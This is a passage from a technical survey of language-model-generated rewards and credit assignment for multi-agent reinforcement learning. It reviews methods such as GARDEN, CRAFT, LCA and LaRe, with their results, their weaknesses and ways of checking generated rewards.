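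Returns rose by 58.2% and 52.5% in the kitchens, and the average win rate rose from 51.0% to 89.9%. This is much better evidence than the March study provides, because the baseline includes hand-written shaping, the scenarios differ from those used in the search, and ten training runs show how much results vary by chance. They vary a lot in Counter Circuit, where a standard error of 15.8 over ten runs implies a standard deviation of about 50 percentage points. Some teams therefore gained far more from the program than others.

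The evidence that GARDEN is a better way to search is weaker, because Urgun ran each kind of search only once. The ten seeds repeat the training but not the writing of the program, so GARDEN's lead of 5.7 percentage points over standard reports comes from comparing one program with another. GARDEN also made 155 calls to the language model, compared with 18 for each alternative. Urgun acknowledges that the comparison doesn't separate the effects of better evidence and more effort.

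The held-out scenarios were not entirely new to him either, because he fixed the split between development and held-out scenarios after pilot experiments that had included one of the held-out battles.

The main doubt about the kitchen results concerns the baseline. JaxMARL's reference setup fades out the native shaping during training, but Urgun kept both the native and the generated rewards at constant strength. This treats them equally, but the native shaping might have done better if it had been faded out as intended. Since he reports the kitchen results only as percentages, readers can't compare his baseline with the returns others have obtained in the same kitchens.

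### Two investigations by the model

Urgun describes two cases from development that show how the model used its access to the recordings. Both concern drafts, not the programs he selected.

Bottleneck has two pots. The model wrote a program to analyse eight recorded episodes of agents trained on the native shaping, and found that the second pot stayed empty in all of them. None of the three measures from the March study would have shown this, because they describe only the cooks and their rewards.

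The model then wrote a reward that accounted for which ingredients were needed, measured routes around walls and shared part of the credit for production between the cooks. In recorded play after training, the new agents used both pots, and average deliveries rose from nine to twelve. In a separate evaluation over 64 episodes, the task return was 33.5% higher. The new reward changed several things at once, so it isn't clear which change made the difference.

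The other case is a battle of five marines against six. A team trained on the first draft of the reward won 22 of 256 episodes. The model examined recordings of the fights and occasions when units could have fired but didn't. It then removed each unit's penalty for its own death, kept a shared reward for preserving the team, and changed the terms for attacking, evading and the end of the battle. With the same training budget and random seed, a team trained on the revised reward won 238 of 256 episodes.

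Penalizing an agent for its own death can create the same conflict as rewarding it for its own onion. A marine that hangs back is more likely to survive, but it leaves the others to fight at worse odds. This conflict may well explain the failure, although the revision again changed several terms, and each draft was used to train only one team.

### When the reward is not enough

Other groups use the language model for more than the reward. In *LAMARL*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) worked with swarms of robots that have to fill a shape on the floor, such as a letter, evenly and without colliding. Each robot sees only its surroundings. The reward generated by the language model gives a robot 1 point if it is inside the shape, has not collided with a neighbour and has finished exploring the free space nearby, and 0 otherwise. When two robots collide, both lose their point, so neither can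 gain by pushing into the other's place.

The language model also writes a *prior policy*, a simple rule that pulls a robot towards the shape, pushes it away from its neighbours and matches its movement to theirs. Training then maximises

$$Q - \alpha\,(\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{a}_{\mathrm{prior}})^2,$$

where $Q$ is the expected return and the second term penalises actions $\mathbf{a}$ that differ from those of the prior policy.

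In simulations with 30 robots, this method covered an average of 58.4% of the shape across all 26 letters. A carefully hand-designed controller covered 58.2%, and robots trained on a hand-written reward covered 56.3%. But the robots with the hand-written reward had no prior policy, so the comparison doesn't show which reward is better. The prior policy reduced the training needed for the letter R from 1,360 episodes to 720. Averaged over all letters, training without it took 1.86 times as long, a ratio Zhu and colleagues present as a 185.9% improvement. For L and T, robots trained on the generated reward without the prior policy still collided after 4,000 episodes.

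The model, OpenAI's o1-preview, produced correct code in 68.5% of 200 attempts. The success rate fell to 40% without a series of guiding questions and to 2.5% without a set of ready-made functions. Zhu and colleagues counted an attempt as correct if its logic matched that of functions they had already accepted. Their claim that the method needs no manual design goes too far, since someone had to write the questions and functions and know what a good answer looked like. They also tested the method on eight real robots and judged by eye that the robots formed every shape with even spacing and no collisions.

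*CRAFT* (Choi, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to divide a difficult task into stages. For two robot arms learning to lift a pot, the stages might be approaching the handles, grasping them and lifting together. For each stage, the model writes one reward for the whole team, which avoids rivalry but leaves credit assignment to the learning algorithm. The team starts each new stage with the policy from the previous one. A vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, checks whether the team has mastered the stage and, if not, suggests changes to the reward.

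In one attempt, the arms kept the pot level but hardly raised it. The lifting reward used the square of the height and had a weight of 80. If the reward was simply the weight times the squared height, lifting the pot by 5 centimetres earned $80 \times 0.05^2 = 0.2$ points. The revision removed the square and raised the weight to 200, so the same lift earned 10 points. It also halved the weight for balance, and the arms then lifted the pot to the required height.

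Choi and colleagues tested the method on this task and on two others with four-legged robots. In Gate, two robots must pass through a narrow gate without colliding. In Seesaw, one balances a seesaw while the other climbs to a platform. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Method | Gate | Seesaw | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward supplied with the environment | 0.6 | 0 | 1.3 |
| CRAFT's final rewards, without stages | 15.0 | 24.7 | 8.0 |
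| Stages, but no revision of the rewards | 27.8 | 21.8 | 25.3 |
| Eureka | 83.3 | 15.0 | 41.3 |
| CRAFT | 78.3 | 59.3 | 94.7 |

The rewards that worked when the team trained in stages were of little use when it trained on the whole task from the start. So a good final reward doesn't guarantee that a team can learn from it, as with Eureka's spinning pen. The exception was Gate, where Eureka did slightly better without any stages. To match CRAFT's training budget, Choi and colleagues limited Eureka to nine programs per search instead of its usual 80.

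These figures average the best three of five attempts, which hides how often the method fails. In Seesaw, only three of CRAFT's five attempts had any success, so the average over all five must be $59.3 \times 3/5$, or about 36%. Choi and colleagues acknowledge the variation and point out that in a simulator one can repeat the process and use only the policies that work. They transferred a Gate policy to two real robots without further training, and it succeeded in 13 of 20 runs.

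### Choosing weights instead of writing code

Wu, Zheng and Xiong (2026), in *LLM-ALSO*, give the language model much less freedom. It writes no code and only sets the weights in a potential that people have defined,

$$\Phi(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{6} w_k\, \phi_k(s), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1,$$

along with the overall strength of the shaping. The task is Level-Based Foraging, a grid game in which agents must work together to collect food. The six components describe progress in collecting, approaching food, exploring the map, being ready to collect together, dividing the targets among the agents, and avoiding erratic behaviour late in training. Every agent receives the same shaping reward, so the model can't set them against each other.

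The method can change the weights during training, but only after testing them. At two fixed points, it copies the current agents into seven branches. Six continue with new weights proposed by the language model, and one continues with the old weights. Under a fixed rule, the method adopts new weights only if their branch does better on the task reward without becoming unstable. In the run that Wu and colleagues show in detail, it adopted new weights at the first point and kept the old ones at the second. The unchanged branch helps distinguish the effect of new weights from ordinary learning progress.

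On the largest map, with three agents and four food items, agents trained with MAPPO averaged a return of 0.72 over training, where 1 is a perfect score. The average was 0.42 with the task reward alone and 0.58 when a language model chose the weights once at the beginning. QMIX, an algorithm that learns the value of each agent's actions, was unsuited to the task, and better shaping couldn't make up for that. Every method failed with QMIX on this map, and the best return at any time was 0.10.

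Every method in the comparison gets the same length of final training, but the total training differs. The initial diagnosis, the six pilot runs and the 14 branches take about 11.4 million steps on top of a final run of 2.05 million. Wu and colleagues don't count the unsuccessful branches as part of the final training, though a designer would still have to run them.

Wu and colleagues don't claim the guarantee of potential-based shaping, because their potential may depend on a record of earlier events as well as on the state. The restricted format rules out many absurd rewards but, like weights on an event list, it prevents the model from rewarding anything the six components don't describe. They list this reliance on the components as a limitation, along with having tested only one game.

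### Partners with different habits

Reward code could in principle produce the partners that event weights cannot. To train a cook who always walks clockwise in Coordination Ring, the code only needs to compare the cook's position at two successive steps. The language model could write the code from a description such as "walks clockwise and lets others pass", so nobody would have to list the relevant events in advance.

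Getting an agent to follow such a description is harder. If the program gives 0.1 points for every clockwise step, an agent that circles the kitchen for 400 steps earns 40 points, as much as it would for two soups. Circling is far easier to learn than cooking, so an agent meant to make soup while walking clockwise may learn only to walk.

The SemDiv method (2025) uses a language model to turn descriptions of partners into reward functions. In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) object that an agent can maximise such a reward without showing the intended behaviour, and that this is especially likely when the outcome also depends on a partner. Their method therefore uses no reward function. The language model describes many kinds of partner, then writes each one directly as a program that chooses actions.

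To check that the descriptions differ, they convert each one into a vector $e_k$ of length 1 that represents its meaning. The distance between two descriptions is

$$\sqrt{2\,(1 - e_k^{\top} e_\ell)},$$

and the diversity of a population is the average distance over all pairs. Nonsense would score well on this measure, so the model first writes more descriptions than needed and then keeps the best ones. A vision-language model watches each finished partner play from several starting positions and judges whether it behaves as described. If it does so too rarely, another model gives advice and the code goes through a further revision.

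Teiletche and colleagues report that partners written as code follow their descriptions more faithfully than partners trained on generated rewards, and that agents trained with the coded partners cooperate more reliably. This is evidence against using generated rewards for this purpose. A plausible reason is that a program written to walk clockwise does so from the start, whereas a partner rewarded for walking clockwise still has to learn to do it. Hand-written logic is harder to produce for tasks such as controlling a robot arm, so generated rewards may still be useful there.

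This method trains its final agent with the coded partners, using the ordinary task reward. In Overcooked, Teiletche and colleagues tested the agent with four unfamiliar partners and recorded its lowest score. This averaged 31.2 over five runs, compared with 11.2 for the best of the other methods and 0 for fictitious co-play. But the standard deviation was 44.6, so the agent must have scored close to zero in some runs. In a game where two agents must agree on a meeting place, the method's lead was only 1.41 to 1.40.

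The test partners were hand-written scripts whose behaviours the researchers hid from the language model, but they still resemble the coded training partners more than they resemble people or trained agents. Gessler and colleagues also conclude from their experiments with varied starts that Overcooked is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. Training with coded partners probably leads the final agent into more parts of the kitchen, which alone could improve its score, even if it doesn't learn to recognise what a partner is trying to do.

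### The claim that reward engineering is ending

In a January 2026 position paper, Su and colleagues argue that designing rewards by hand is "approaching obsolescence" for teams of agents. People would describe what they want in ordinary language, and a language model would turn the description into rewards and adapt them as the agents learn. Their main evidence is Eureka, CARD and DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained on problems whose answers a program can check. None of these involves a team of agents, and they concede that demonstrations with several agents "remain limited". They also mistake CARD's comparison of successful and failed attempts for a language model's judgement of behaviour.

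To their credit, they propose five experiments that could prove them wrong. The studies above now answer some of these questions in part:

- *Can generated rewards match those of experts in difficult team tasks?* GARDEN beat the native shaping in all four held-out scenarios. In Overcooked, though, that shaping consists of three simple events at a constant strength, which is hardly the best an expert could do.
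- *Does one description work under different conditions?* Urgun's combat program, developed with five and eight allies, also worked with ten. He still needed a separate search for cooking.
- *Can a language model adapt rewards when conditions change?* Wu and colleagues adapt them as the agents improve, but the game itself stays the same.
- *Does the approach scale to 50 agents?* The largest team here has 30 robots, all following the same policy.
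- *Do people find descriptions easier to understand and correct than code?* Su and colleagues suggest testing this with 60 participants, and none of these studies does so.

The last question matters for their argument that rewards in ordinary language are easier to supervise. Agents train on the code, and two programs written for the same description can produce very different behavior. Both drafts for the five marines had the goal of defeating the enemy, but one team won 9% of its battles and the other won 93%. A manager who approved that goal would not have learned about the penalty for dying. A person or a model had to do a reward engineer's work of studying the recordings and changing the terms.

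People still did much of the design in these studies. Zhu and colleagues supplied ready-made functions, Choi and colleagues supplied an example reward, and Wu and colleagues supplied all six components. Su and colleagues expect that, in the near future, language models will draft rewards and engineers will refine them. The results so far support this forecast better than the stronger claim in their paper's title.

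## Language models that judge behaviour and assign credit

A language model can also supply a reward without writing the reward program. It judges a text description of what the agents did, and ordinary software converts the judgement into a numerical reward. This suits goals that are easier to recognise than to define. Developers don't have to write a detector for "polite" or "in the way" if the model can apply those terms correctly, but they still have to turn the game into text.

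### Verdicts on whole games

Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, tried this with GPT-3, which is now long out of date. Their prompt describes the task, the user's goal and the outcome of an episode, and then asks whether the outcome satisfies the goal. A "yes" earns the agent 1 point and a "no" earns 0. The user states the goal once, before training begins. They tested three kinds of game:

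- In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the agent accepts or rejects. If it rejects, neither gets anything. One goal was to reject any offer below 30%. GPT-3 had to infer such goals from ten examples, or from one example with an explanation.
- In four matrix games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-3 had to pick the outcomes that satisfy a principle such as equality. It received no examples.
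- In Deal or No Deal, the agent bargains with a fixed partner over books, hats and balls, and has to do so in a certain style, such as stubborn or competitive. GPT-3 saw three examples with short explanations.

In the first and third games, the comparison method was a classifier trained on the same examples. In the matrix games, it was GPT-3 without the goal. All figures are percentages.

| Game | GPT-3's labels correct | Its agents correct | Comparison labels correct | Comparison agents correct | Agents with the true reward |
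|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 91 | 90 | 67 | 67 | 100 |
| Matrix games | 61 | 88 | 19 | 54 | 100 |
| Deal or No Deal | 90 | 80 | 50 | 33 | 84 |

In the matrix games, the agents did better than GPT-3, which judged them, because an agent needs to find only one correct outcome, while GPT-3 got no credit for an answer that included any incorrect outcome.

A classifier can also label games about as accurately as GPT-3 and still train much worse agents. This happened with the "versatile" style, in which a negotiator never makes the same proposal twice. The classifier answered "no" for 96% of games, when "no" was correct for about 70%. Always answering "no" would be right for those 70% but would teach the agent nothing, because every game would earn zero reward.

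Kwon and colleagues also asked ten people to choose a negotiating style and label three example games. They trained one agent on each person's labels and another on the same labels reversed. When participants rated how well each agent matched their style, the first averaged 3.7 out of 5 and the second 1.6. The reversed-label agent is a weak baseline, so this shows that the labels had an effect but not how good the result was.

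One verdict per game gives a team too little feedback to learn a long task. In Overcooked, a single "yes" or "no" after 400 steps would be even sparser than a reward of 20 points per soup, and it wouldn't show which cook had earned it. Asking a language model about each of the two cooks at every step would take 200 million questions in a training run of 100 million steps.

### A separate ranking for each agent

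Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, have the language model judge a few thousand single moves and train a small network on the answers. The network then scores every step of training. Their method is called LLM-guided credit assignment (LCA) and works as follows:

1. A program runs one episode without a time limit until the team completes the task, and notes the states in which the team reward wasn't zero. Descriptions of these states tell the language model what the key steps are.
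2. The program samples pairs of successive states and describes each pair from every agent's viewpoint, with that agent as the "ego" and the others as "teammates".
3. For each agent, the language model judges whether the agent's action helped the team. If it did, the later state ranks above the earlier one, and otherwise below it.
4. A network $\sigma_i$ learns to give agent $i$'s higher-ranked states higher scores. Agents with the same role share one network.
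5. During training, agent $i$ receives the change in its score,

$$r_i = \sigma_i(o_i') - \sigma_i(o_i),$$

where $o_i$ and $o_i'$ are its views of the two states. If the agent stands still, it receives 0.

Suppose one cook adds the third onion while the other steps into the corridor and blocks it. Anyone ranking the whole kitchen before and after would have to weigh the good move against the bad one, and the two might cancel out. LCA instead ranks the later state higher for the first cook and lower for the second.

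The prompt also has to explain how the agents depend on each other. In one task, two agents must press two switches. If each waits to see which switch the other chooses, neither makes progress. Lin and colleagues therefore tell the language model to assume that the teammate will take the best action for the team. This prevents deadlock and gives an agent no reason to do a lazy partner's job. However, the assumption could be a poor one with an unfamiliar partner, who may need that kind of help.

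In another task, one agent heals victims while the other clears rubble. The prompt lists the pieces of rubble that block the only passage to an area and states that the healer goes first to victims it can already reach. The prompt therefore contains much of the planning, and a program has to work out which routes are blocked before the language model can judge anything.

### Why inconsistent rankings give small rewards

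The network's scores determine a probability that state $a$ ranks above state $b$,

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\sigma(a) - \sigma(b))}}.$$

Suppose the language model answers the same question several times and puts $a$ first in a fraction $c$ of its answers. Training minimises

$$-c \log P - (1 - c) \log (1 - P),$$

which is lowest at $P = c$. If we look at this pair alone, the difference in scores is then

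$$\sigma(a) - \sigma(b) = \log \frac{c}{1 - c}.$$

Nine votes out of ten give a score difference of 2.2, six out of ten give 0.4, and an even split gives 0. *Navigating Noisy Feedback* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on single agents by largely the same group, proves the last case. Because the reward is the difference between successive scores, it approaches zero where the language model gives conflicting answers. If the score itself were the reward, the agent would still get points when two scores were equal, whether both were high or both were low.

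Rewarding the change in score from one step to the next also discourages waiting. Suppose a state next to the goal scores 3 and the goal scores 4. If the reward is the score itself, an agent earns 3 points for every step it waits beside the goal but 4 points only once, for finishing. If the reward is the change in score, waiting earns nothing and finishing earns 1 point.

Both papers describe this reward as potential-based, but the guarantee for potential-based shaping doesn't cover it. The formula leaves out the discount factor, and in the 2024 experiments the agents train on the learned reward instead of adding it to a task reward, so if the scores are wrong, the agent learns the wrong goal. LCA's exception for standing still also weakens the protection against loops. If a teammate's move lowers an agent's score while the agent waits, the agent isn't penalised, and it can then earn reward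 by raising its score back to the earlier level.

### Results in three team tasks

Muhan Lin's master's thesis, *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models* (2025), combines the two papers and describes the team experiments in detail. Besides the switch and rubble tasks, these include Pistonball, in which five pistons move up and down to roll a ball to the left. The table shows how agents performed when the language model ranked each pair once.

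| | Two switches | Victims and rubble | Pistonball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Ranked pairs | 4,400 | 2,000 per agent | 1,000 |
| Training steps | 250,000 | 210,000 | 18,000 |
| GPT-4o | Best possible return | Best possible return | Useful, but slower to learn |
| Llama 3.1, 70B (compressed) | Slower to learn | Best possible return | Best possible return |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Failed | Best possible return | Best possible return |

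The largest model was not always the best judge. GPT-4o had some trouble with the physics of Pistonball, where both smaller models did well.

The comparison methods were MAPPO with the team reward, MAPPO with additional hand-written rewards for each agent (in the first two tasks), and QMIX and VDN, two algorithms that split the team's expected return among the agents. None learned as fast as LCA when GPT-4o did the ranking. But Lin notes that QMIX and VDN begin to learn much faster after a few hundred thousand steps, when LCA's training is already over. The results therefore show that LCA learns quickly, but not whether it ends up better. The hand-written rewards were also sparse. For example, they gave 1 point for pressing a switch, though a designer could easily have rewarded getting closer to one.

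In a fairer comparison, a hand-written ranking rule replaced the language model and worked about as well as GPT-4o overall. In the task with victims and rubble, GPT-4o led to slightly faster learning. The rule always sent the clearing agent to the rubble that blocked a passage, even when the agent was next to harmless rubble that it would have to come back for later. All these results are averages over only three training runs.

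### How much error is tolerable

The 2024 experiments measured ranking errors directly in three grid worlds, where an agent must reach a target behind zero, one or two locked doors. Each table cell shows the percentage of 1,000 pairs that the language model ranked correctly, then the percentage for the network trained on its rankings. Guessing would give 50%.

| Locked doors | Llama 3, 8B | Mixtral | Llama 3, 70B | GPT-4 |
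|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69 → 77 | 76 → 89 | 93 → 98 | 100 → 100 |
| One | 54 → 55 | 65 → 74 | 89 → 97 | 98 → 98 |
| Two | 58 → 66 | 60 → 66 | 90 → 96 | 99 → 99 |

The network usually makes fewer mistakes than the language model whose rankings it was trained on, because an isolated wrong answer has little influence if the answers about similar pairs are right. With one query per pair, agents learned well from the two stronger models' rankings, but with the two weaker models they failed wherever there was a locked door. So ranking 74% of pairs correctly wasn't enough for a network to be useful in these tasks, while 96% was.

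To test whether repeated questions help, Lin and colleagues took correct rankings for the world with two doors and reversed some at random. At 60% accuracy, agents trained on a single set of rankings earned a return of about zero, while those trained on ten sets came close to the best possible return.

This is less surprising given how rarely the majority is wrong. If each of ten answers is right with a probability of 0.6, independently of the others, the majority is right 63% of the time, wrong 17% of the time and evenly split otherwise. Using ten answers instead of one therefore reduces the share of misleading rewards from 40% to 17%, and two thirds of these come from a vote of six to four, which gives only a small reward.

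The calculation and the experiment both depend on the model's errors being independent. A language model that misjudges a situation is likely to give the same wrong answer ten times, and the method treats that answer as certain. Something like this happened with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward without falling. The models were prompted to compare the robot's speed in successive states. The weaker models' rankings rewarded moving ever faster, and agents did better with the plain score as their reward. Repeating the question wouldn't have corrected this, because the error was consistent.

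The test with a real model used Mixtral, whose rankings were the least consistent and so could improve the most with repeated queries. Querying it five times per pair led to faster learning and higher returns than querying it once in all four tasks tested. The difference was clearest in the world with one door. The tests did not include the world with two doors, where the simulated errors had given a striking result.

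Lin repeated the simulation for teams with accuracies of 70% and 80%, and reports that the tolerance for noise holds there too. With two queries per pair, the compressed Llama model also overtook the comparison methods in the two-switch task, where it had been slow with one query per pair.

### Measurements written as code, credit learned from results

*Latent Reward* (Qu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents LaRe, a method in which a language model writes code that returns several measurements of each step instead of a reward. For a simulated humanoid that has to stand up, one such function measured the torso's height, orientation and speed, the joints' angles and speeds, and the effort used.

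A second network, the *decoder*, learns how many points the measurements are worth. LaRe is meant for tasks in which only the total reward $R$ for the episode is known, so the decoder $f$ learns to make its points add up to that total:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(R - \sum_t f\big(\phi(s_t, a_t)\big)\Big)^2\Big],$$

where $\phi$ is the function that the language model wrote. In a team, the decoder can give each agent different points for the same step.

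Before training, LaRe uses a step that Qu and colleagues call self-verification, in which GPT-4o writes five candidate functions and then combines them into one. A program runs the combined function on randomly collected states and returns any error message to GPT-4o until the code works. All the functions ran with this check, whereas without it none ran for one team task and only 20% to 40% ran for three other tasks.

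The check finds code that crashes, but not code that measures the wrong thing. The humanoid function, for example, rates the torso's orientation by adding the absolute values of the four numbers that describe it. Half a turn about any of the torso's axes only rearranges these numbers and changes their signs, so a robot on its feet gets the same rating as one on its head. The decoder offers some protection, because it can learn from the results to give a useless measurement little influence.

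Qu and colleagues tested LaRe with 6, 15 and 30 agents in two games. In Cooperative Navigation, agents must cover a set of landmarks without colliding, and in Predator-Prey they chase faster prey. LaRe did better than every other method that spreads an episode's total reward over its steps. It did about as well as training on the true reward at every step, and sometimes better. When the researchers gave every agent the average of the team's points, returns fell sharply, so much of the benefit came from dividing credit among agents.

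The measurements help because they leave out most of what doesn't matter. In Cooperative Navigation with six agents, they reduced 26 observed numbers to between five and six on average. Their average correlation with the true reward was 0.50, compared with 0.02 for the raw numbers. In Predator-Prey, the correlation was only 0.12, compared with 0.01 for the raw numbers.

GPT-4o might have seen these games in its training data, so the researchers invented a new one, in which three agents spread out to form the largest triangle they can while avoiding obstacles. Agents trained with LaRe again did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. In three StarCraft battles, LaRe beat the other methods of spreading the total reward. But the version used in StarCraft gave the whole team one shared reward, and in the battle with the most varied units, its agents did much worse than agents trained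 on the true step-by-step reward.

In most of these tasks, the true reward arrives at every step, and the experiment withholds it until the end. In Overcooked, the task reward is sparse, so a decoder that fitted the totals perfectly could simply reproduce that sparse reward. One task, in which a simulated robot had to run a certain distance, gave only a success signal at the end. LaRe did better than the two other methods tested on it, but the task involved a single robot rather than a team.

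### Judging compared with writing code

Unlike Eureka, the methods in this section don't search over rewards, so they can train the agents once instead of 80 times.

| Method | Calls to the language model | What produces the reward | What people can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on episodes | Up to one per training episode | The language model | The prompt and every verdict |
| LCA | 1,000 to 4,400, with one query per pair | A small network | The prompt and the rankings |
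| LaRe | 6, plus repairs | Code and a small network | The measurements, but not their value |
| Eureka | 80 | Code | The whole reward |

Once training has begun, all but the first method require little computation at each step. Episode verdicts require the most computation over long training, because a run of 100 million steps in Overcooked contains 250,000 episodes, and each would need a verdict.

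Reward programs are the easiest to inspect. A reader can find a missing guard condition in the code and fix it with one line. In LCA, a person can check any of the rankings but can't fix a mistake in the network by editing one line. In LaRe, a person can see that the code measures the distance to a landmark, but not how much reward the decoder assigns for that distance.

Reward programs and language model judges also make different mistakes. A faulty condition in a reward program gives the wrong points every time it applies, so an agent can exploit it reliably. Some of a judge's mistakes are scattered, and repeating the question and training on many examples reduce their effect. Others come from a misleading prompt or a gap in the model's understanding. These recur like a bug in a reward program, but there is no faulty line of code to find. In a comparison modelled on Eureka, Qu and colleagues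 had the language model write the final reward formula as well as the measurements. The learned decoder led to better results than this formula on two simulated robots, perhaps because the formula combined sensible measurements badly, as the expert's reward for the kettle did.

LCA's network also stays the same while the agents train, so it shares the weakness of the fixed success classifiers that VICE was designed to replace. Lin and colleagues suggest alternating between training the agents and collecting new pairs, but leave this to future work.

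Language-model judges do have one advantage in designing rewards for a considerate or obstructive cook. A search that selects rewards by task return has no basis for favouring either cook, and neither does LaRe's decoder, which learns only from the totals. A language model that ranks single moves could rank stepping aside above stepping into the corridor, whatever the effect on the soups, as long as the description includes where the partner is heading. Neither of Lin's papers tests such a preference, because both measure success by how well and how quickly the team finishes.

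## How generated rewards are checked and where they fail

A generated reward program can crash, reward the wrong behaviour, or reward the right behaviour in a way that agents can't learn from. Designers run the quickest checks first because training is slow. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of these failures. Wang and colleagues generated rewards for single agents, mostly in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. In KeyCorridor, the key is in a room off a corridor. They were also testing their own method for revising rewards, so the evaluation was not independent.

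### Does the code run?

Validation runs the program on sample inputs before any training to catch syntax errors, missing variables and outputs of the wrong type. Wang and colleagues gave three recent language models a full description of the available variables and actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 80 programs and Claude Opus 5 produced 76, and none were rejected. DeepSeek V4 Pro produced 80 valid programs and 29 invalid ones, a failure rate of 27%. Most of the invalid programs violated the format rather than containing errors in the reward. In 14 cases the software couldn't find the function in the reply, and in 11 the code imported a forbidden module.

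The failure rate depends on the task as well as the model. In one comparison on two simulated running robots, only five of ten planned runs on one robot and four of ten on the other produced usable results, because of validation failures.

Sun and colleagues point out that a language model may respond to an error message by changing the logic of the reward, so they discard code that crashes and request a new program. Suppose a program rewards picking up a dish only if `dish_needed` is true, but that variable doesn't exist. The model could fix the crash by deleting the condition, but the program would then no longer prevent the dish loop described earlier.

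Validation also misses code that runs without errors but gets the game's rules wrong. In MiniGrid, action 0 turns the agent left and action 2 moves it forward. When given a shorter description of the game, Haiku sometimes mixed up these numbers and wrote code that rewarded the wrong action.

### Limits on the size of the reward

Urgun and Gungor cap the generated reward at each step. This prevents a single faulty term, such as a division by a tiny distance, from overwhelming the task reward. However, small rewards can still add up over an episode. With a cap of 1 point per step, the dish loop would still earn 200 points in 400 steps, as much as the task reward for ten soups.

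Wang and colleagues call this problem *reward flooding*. One program for DoorKey gave 0.02 points for every step forward, so 50 steps earned 1 point, the most that MiniGrid gives for reaching the goal. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes. A reward of 0.02 is too small for any sensible per-step limit to reject, but a limit on the total would have helped, as would a memory that lets the program reward each milestone only once.

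Another precaution is to scale down the whole generated reward, as Urgun does in Overcooked by multiplying it by 0.1. Like fading out a shaping reward, this makes the dish loop yield less reward than cooking, but an untrained agent may still learn the loop first.

### Agreement with a trusted ranking

If recordings of good and bad behaviour already exist, the reward program can score them before a new agent is trained. Sun and colleagues require a revised reward to rank successful attempts above failed ones in more than 80% of cases. This test can't screen the first program, because there are no recordings yet. A reward can also pass the test and still favour failure, as the earlier example of a slow failure showed.

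*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* uses a person's preferences instead of success and failure. Its *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* builds on a standard measure of agreement between rankings, Kendall's tau-b:

$$\tau_b = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + T_r)(P + Q + T_h)}}.$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $T_r$ counts the pairs that tie only under the reward, and $T_h$ those that tie only for the person. A value of 1 means full agreement and −1 means complete disagreement. The person doesn't have to rank every pair.

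Suppose a person ranks four recordings, which form six pairs. The reward orders five of the pairs as the person does, but the sixth pair, the considerate cook and the obstructive cook, earn the same reward. The coefficient is then $5/\sqrt{6 \times 5} \approx 0.91$. This score looks good even though the reward misses the one difference the designer wanted to capture, so it helps to check the individual pairs as well as the coefficient.

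The metric does help people tune rewards by hand. In a study for *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), the final rewards people designed with it led to higher success rates than those designed without it. People using the metric also reported a 30% lower mental workload, though they still revised their designs 40 times.

### Comparing rewards without training

Testing a reward by training an agent on it can miss errors in the reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three places. A person prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C above B. The trained agent still goes to A, as intended. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst choice.

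Their alternative, the *EPIC distance* (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), compares two reward functions directly. It first removes any potential-based shaping, because such shaping doesn't change which policies are best:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

The capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. If $R$ consists only of potential-based shaping, the terms cancel to zero. The method then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two resulting rewards over a sample of transitions and converts it to a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

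In a small grid world, Gleave and colleagues measured a distance of 0.27 between two rewards that lead to the same best path when every move succeeds. If the floor is slippery, the best paths differ, because one of the rewards heavily penalises falling off a cliff. Training an agent on the dry floor would not have revealed this difference.

They also prove that a small distance limits how much return an agent can lose by training on reward $B$ instead of reward $A$:

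$$\text{loss} \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A \rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B).$$

$\lVert R_A \rVert_2$ is the typical size of the reward, and $K$ is larger when the sample poorly covers what the trained agents do. The limit is loose. In an endless game where a team earns 20 points every 40 steps, with $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted return is about 40. The typical size of the reward is $20/\sqrt{40} \approx 3.2$, so even with $K = 1$, the permitted loss is about 5,060 times the distance. The formula rules out losing the entire return only if the distance is below about 0.008. *STARC* (2023) similarly criticizes EPIC for not limiting the loss relative to the available return.

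The choice of transitions also matters. Gleave and colleagues built a reward, Mirage, that matches the true reward except near one rarely visited place, where it is higher than at the real goal. They compared Mirage with an ordinary learned reward in a maze. Training on the true reward gave a return of −5.2, where closer to zero is better.

| Reward | Distance, random play | Distance, random and expert play | Return after training |
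|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

When tested on transitions from random play, Mirage looks better than the learned reward, although agents trained on Mirage do far worse. Adding expert play reveals the flaw, because the expert gets past the wall and random moves from there lead to the trap. Anyone checking a generated reward has the same problem, since they don't know in advance where an agent will find a loophole.

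EPIC also needs a reference reward. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) adds that calculating the distance exactly requires every transition, which is feasible only in small environments. In Overcooked, the task reward could be the reference, but every potential-based shaping of it would then have a distance of zero, whether it made learning faster or slower. The distance measures whether two rewards favour the same behaviour, but a designer generating shaping rewards also needs to know whether agents can learn from them.

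### Trial training

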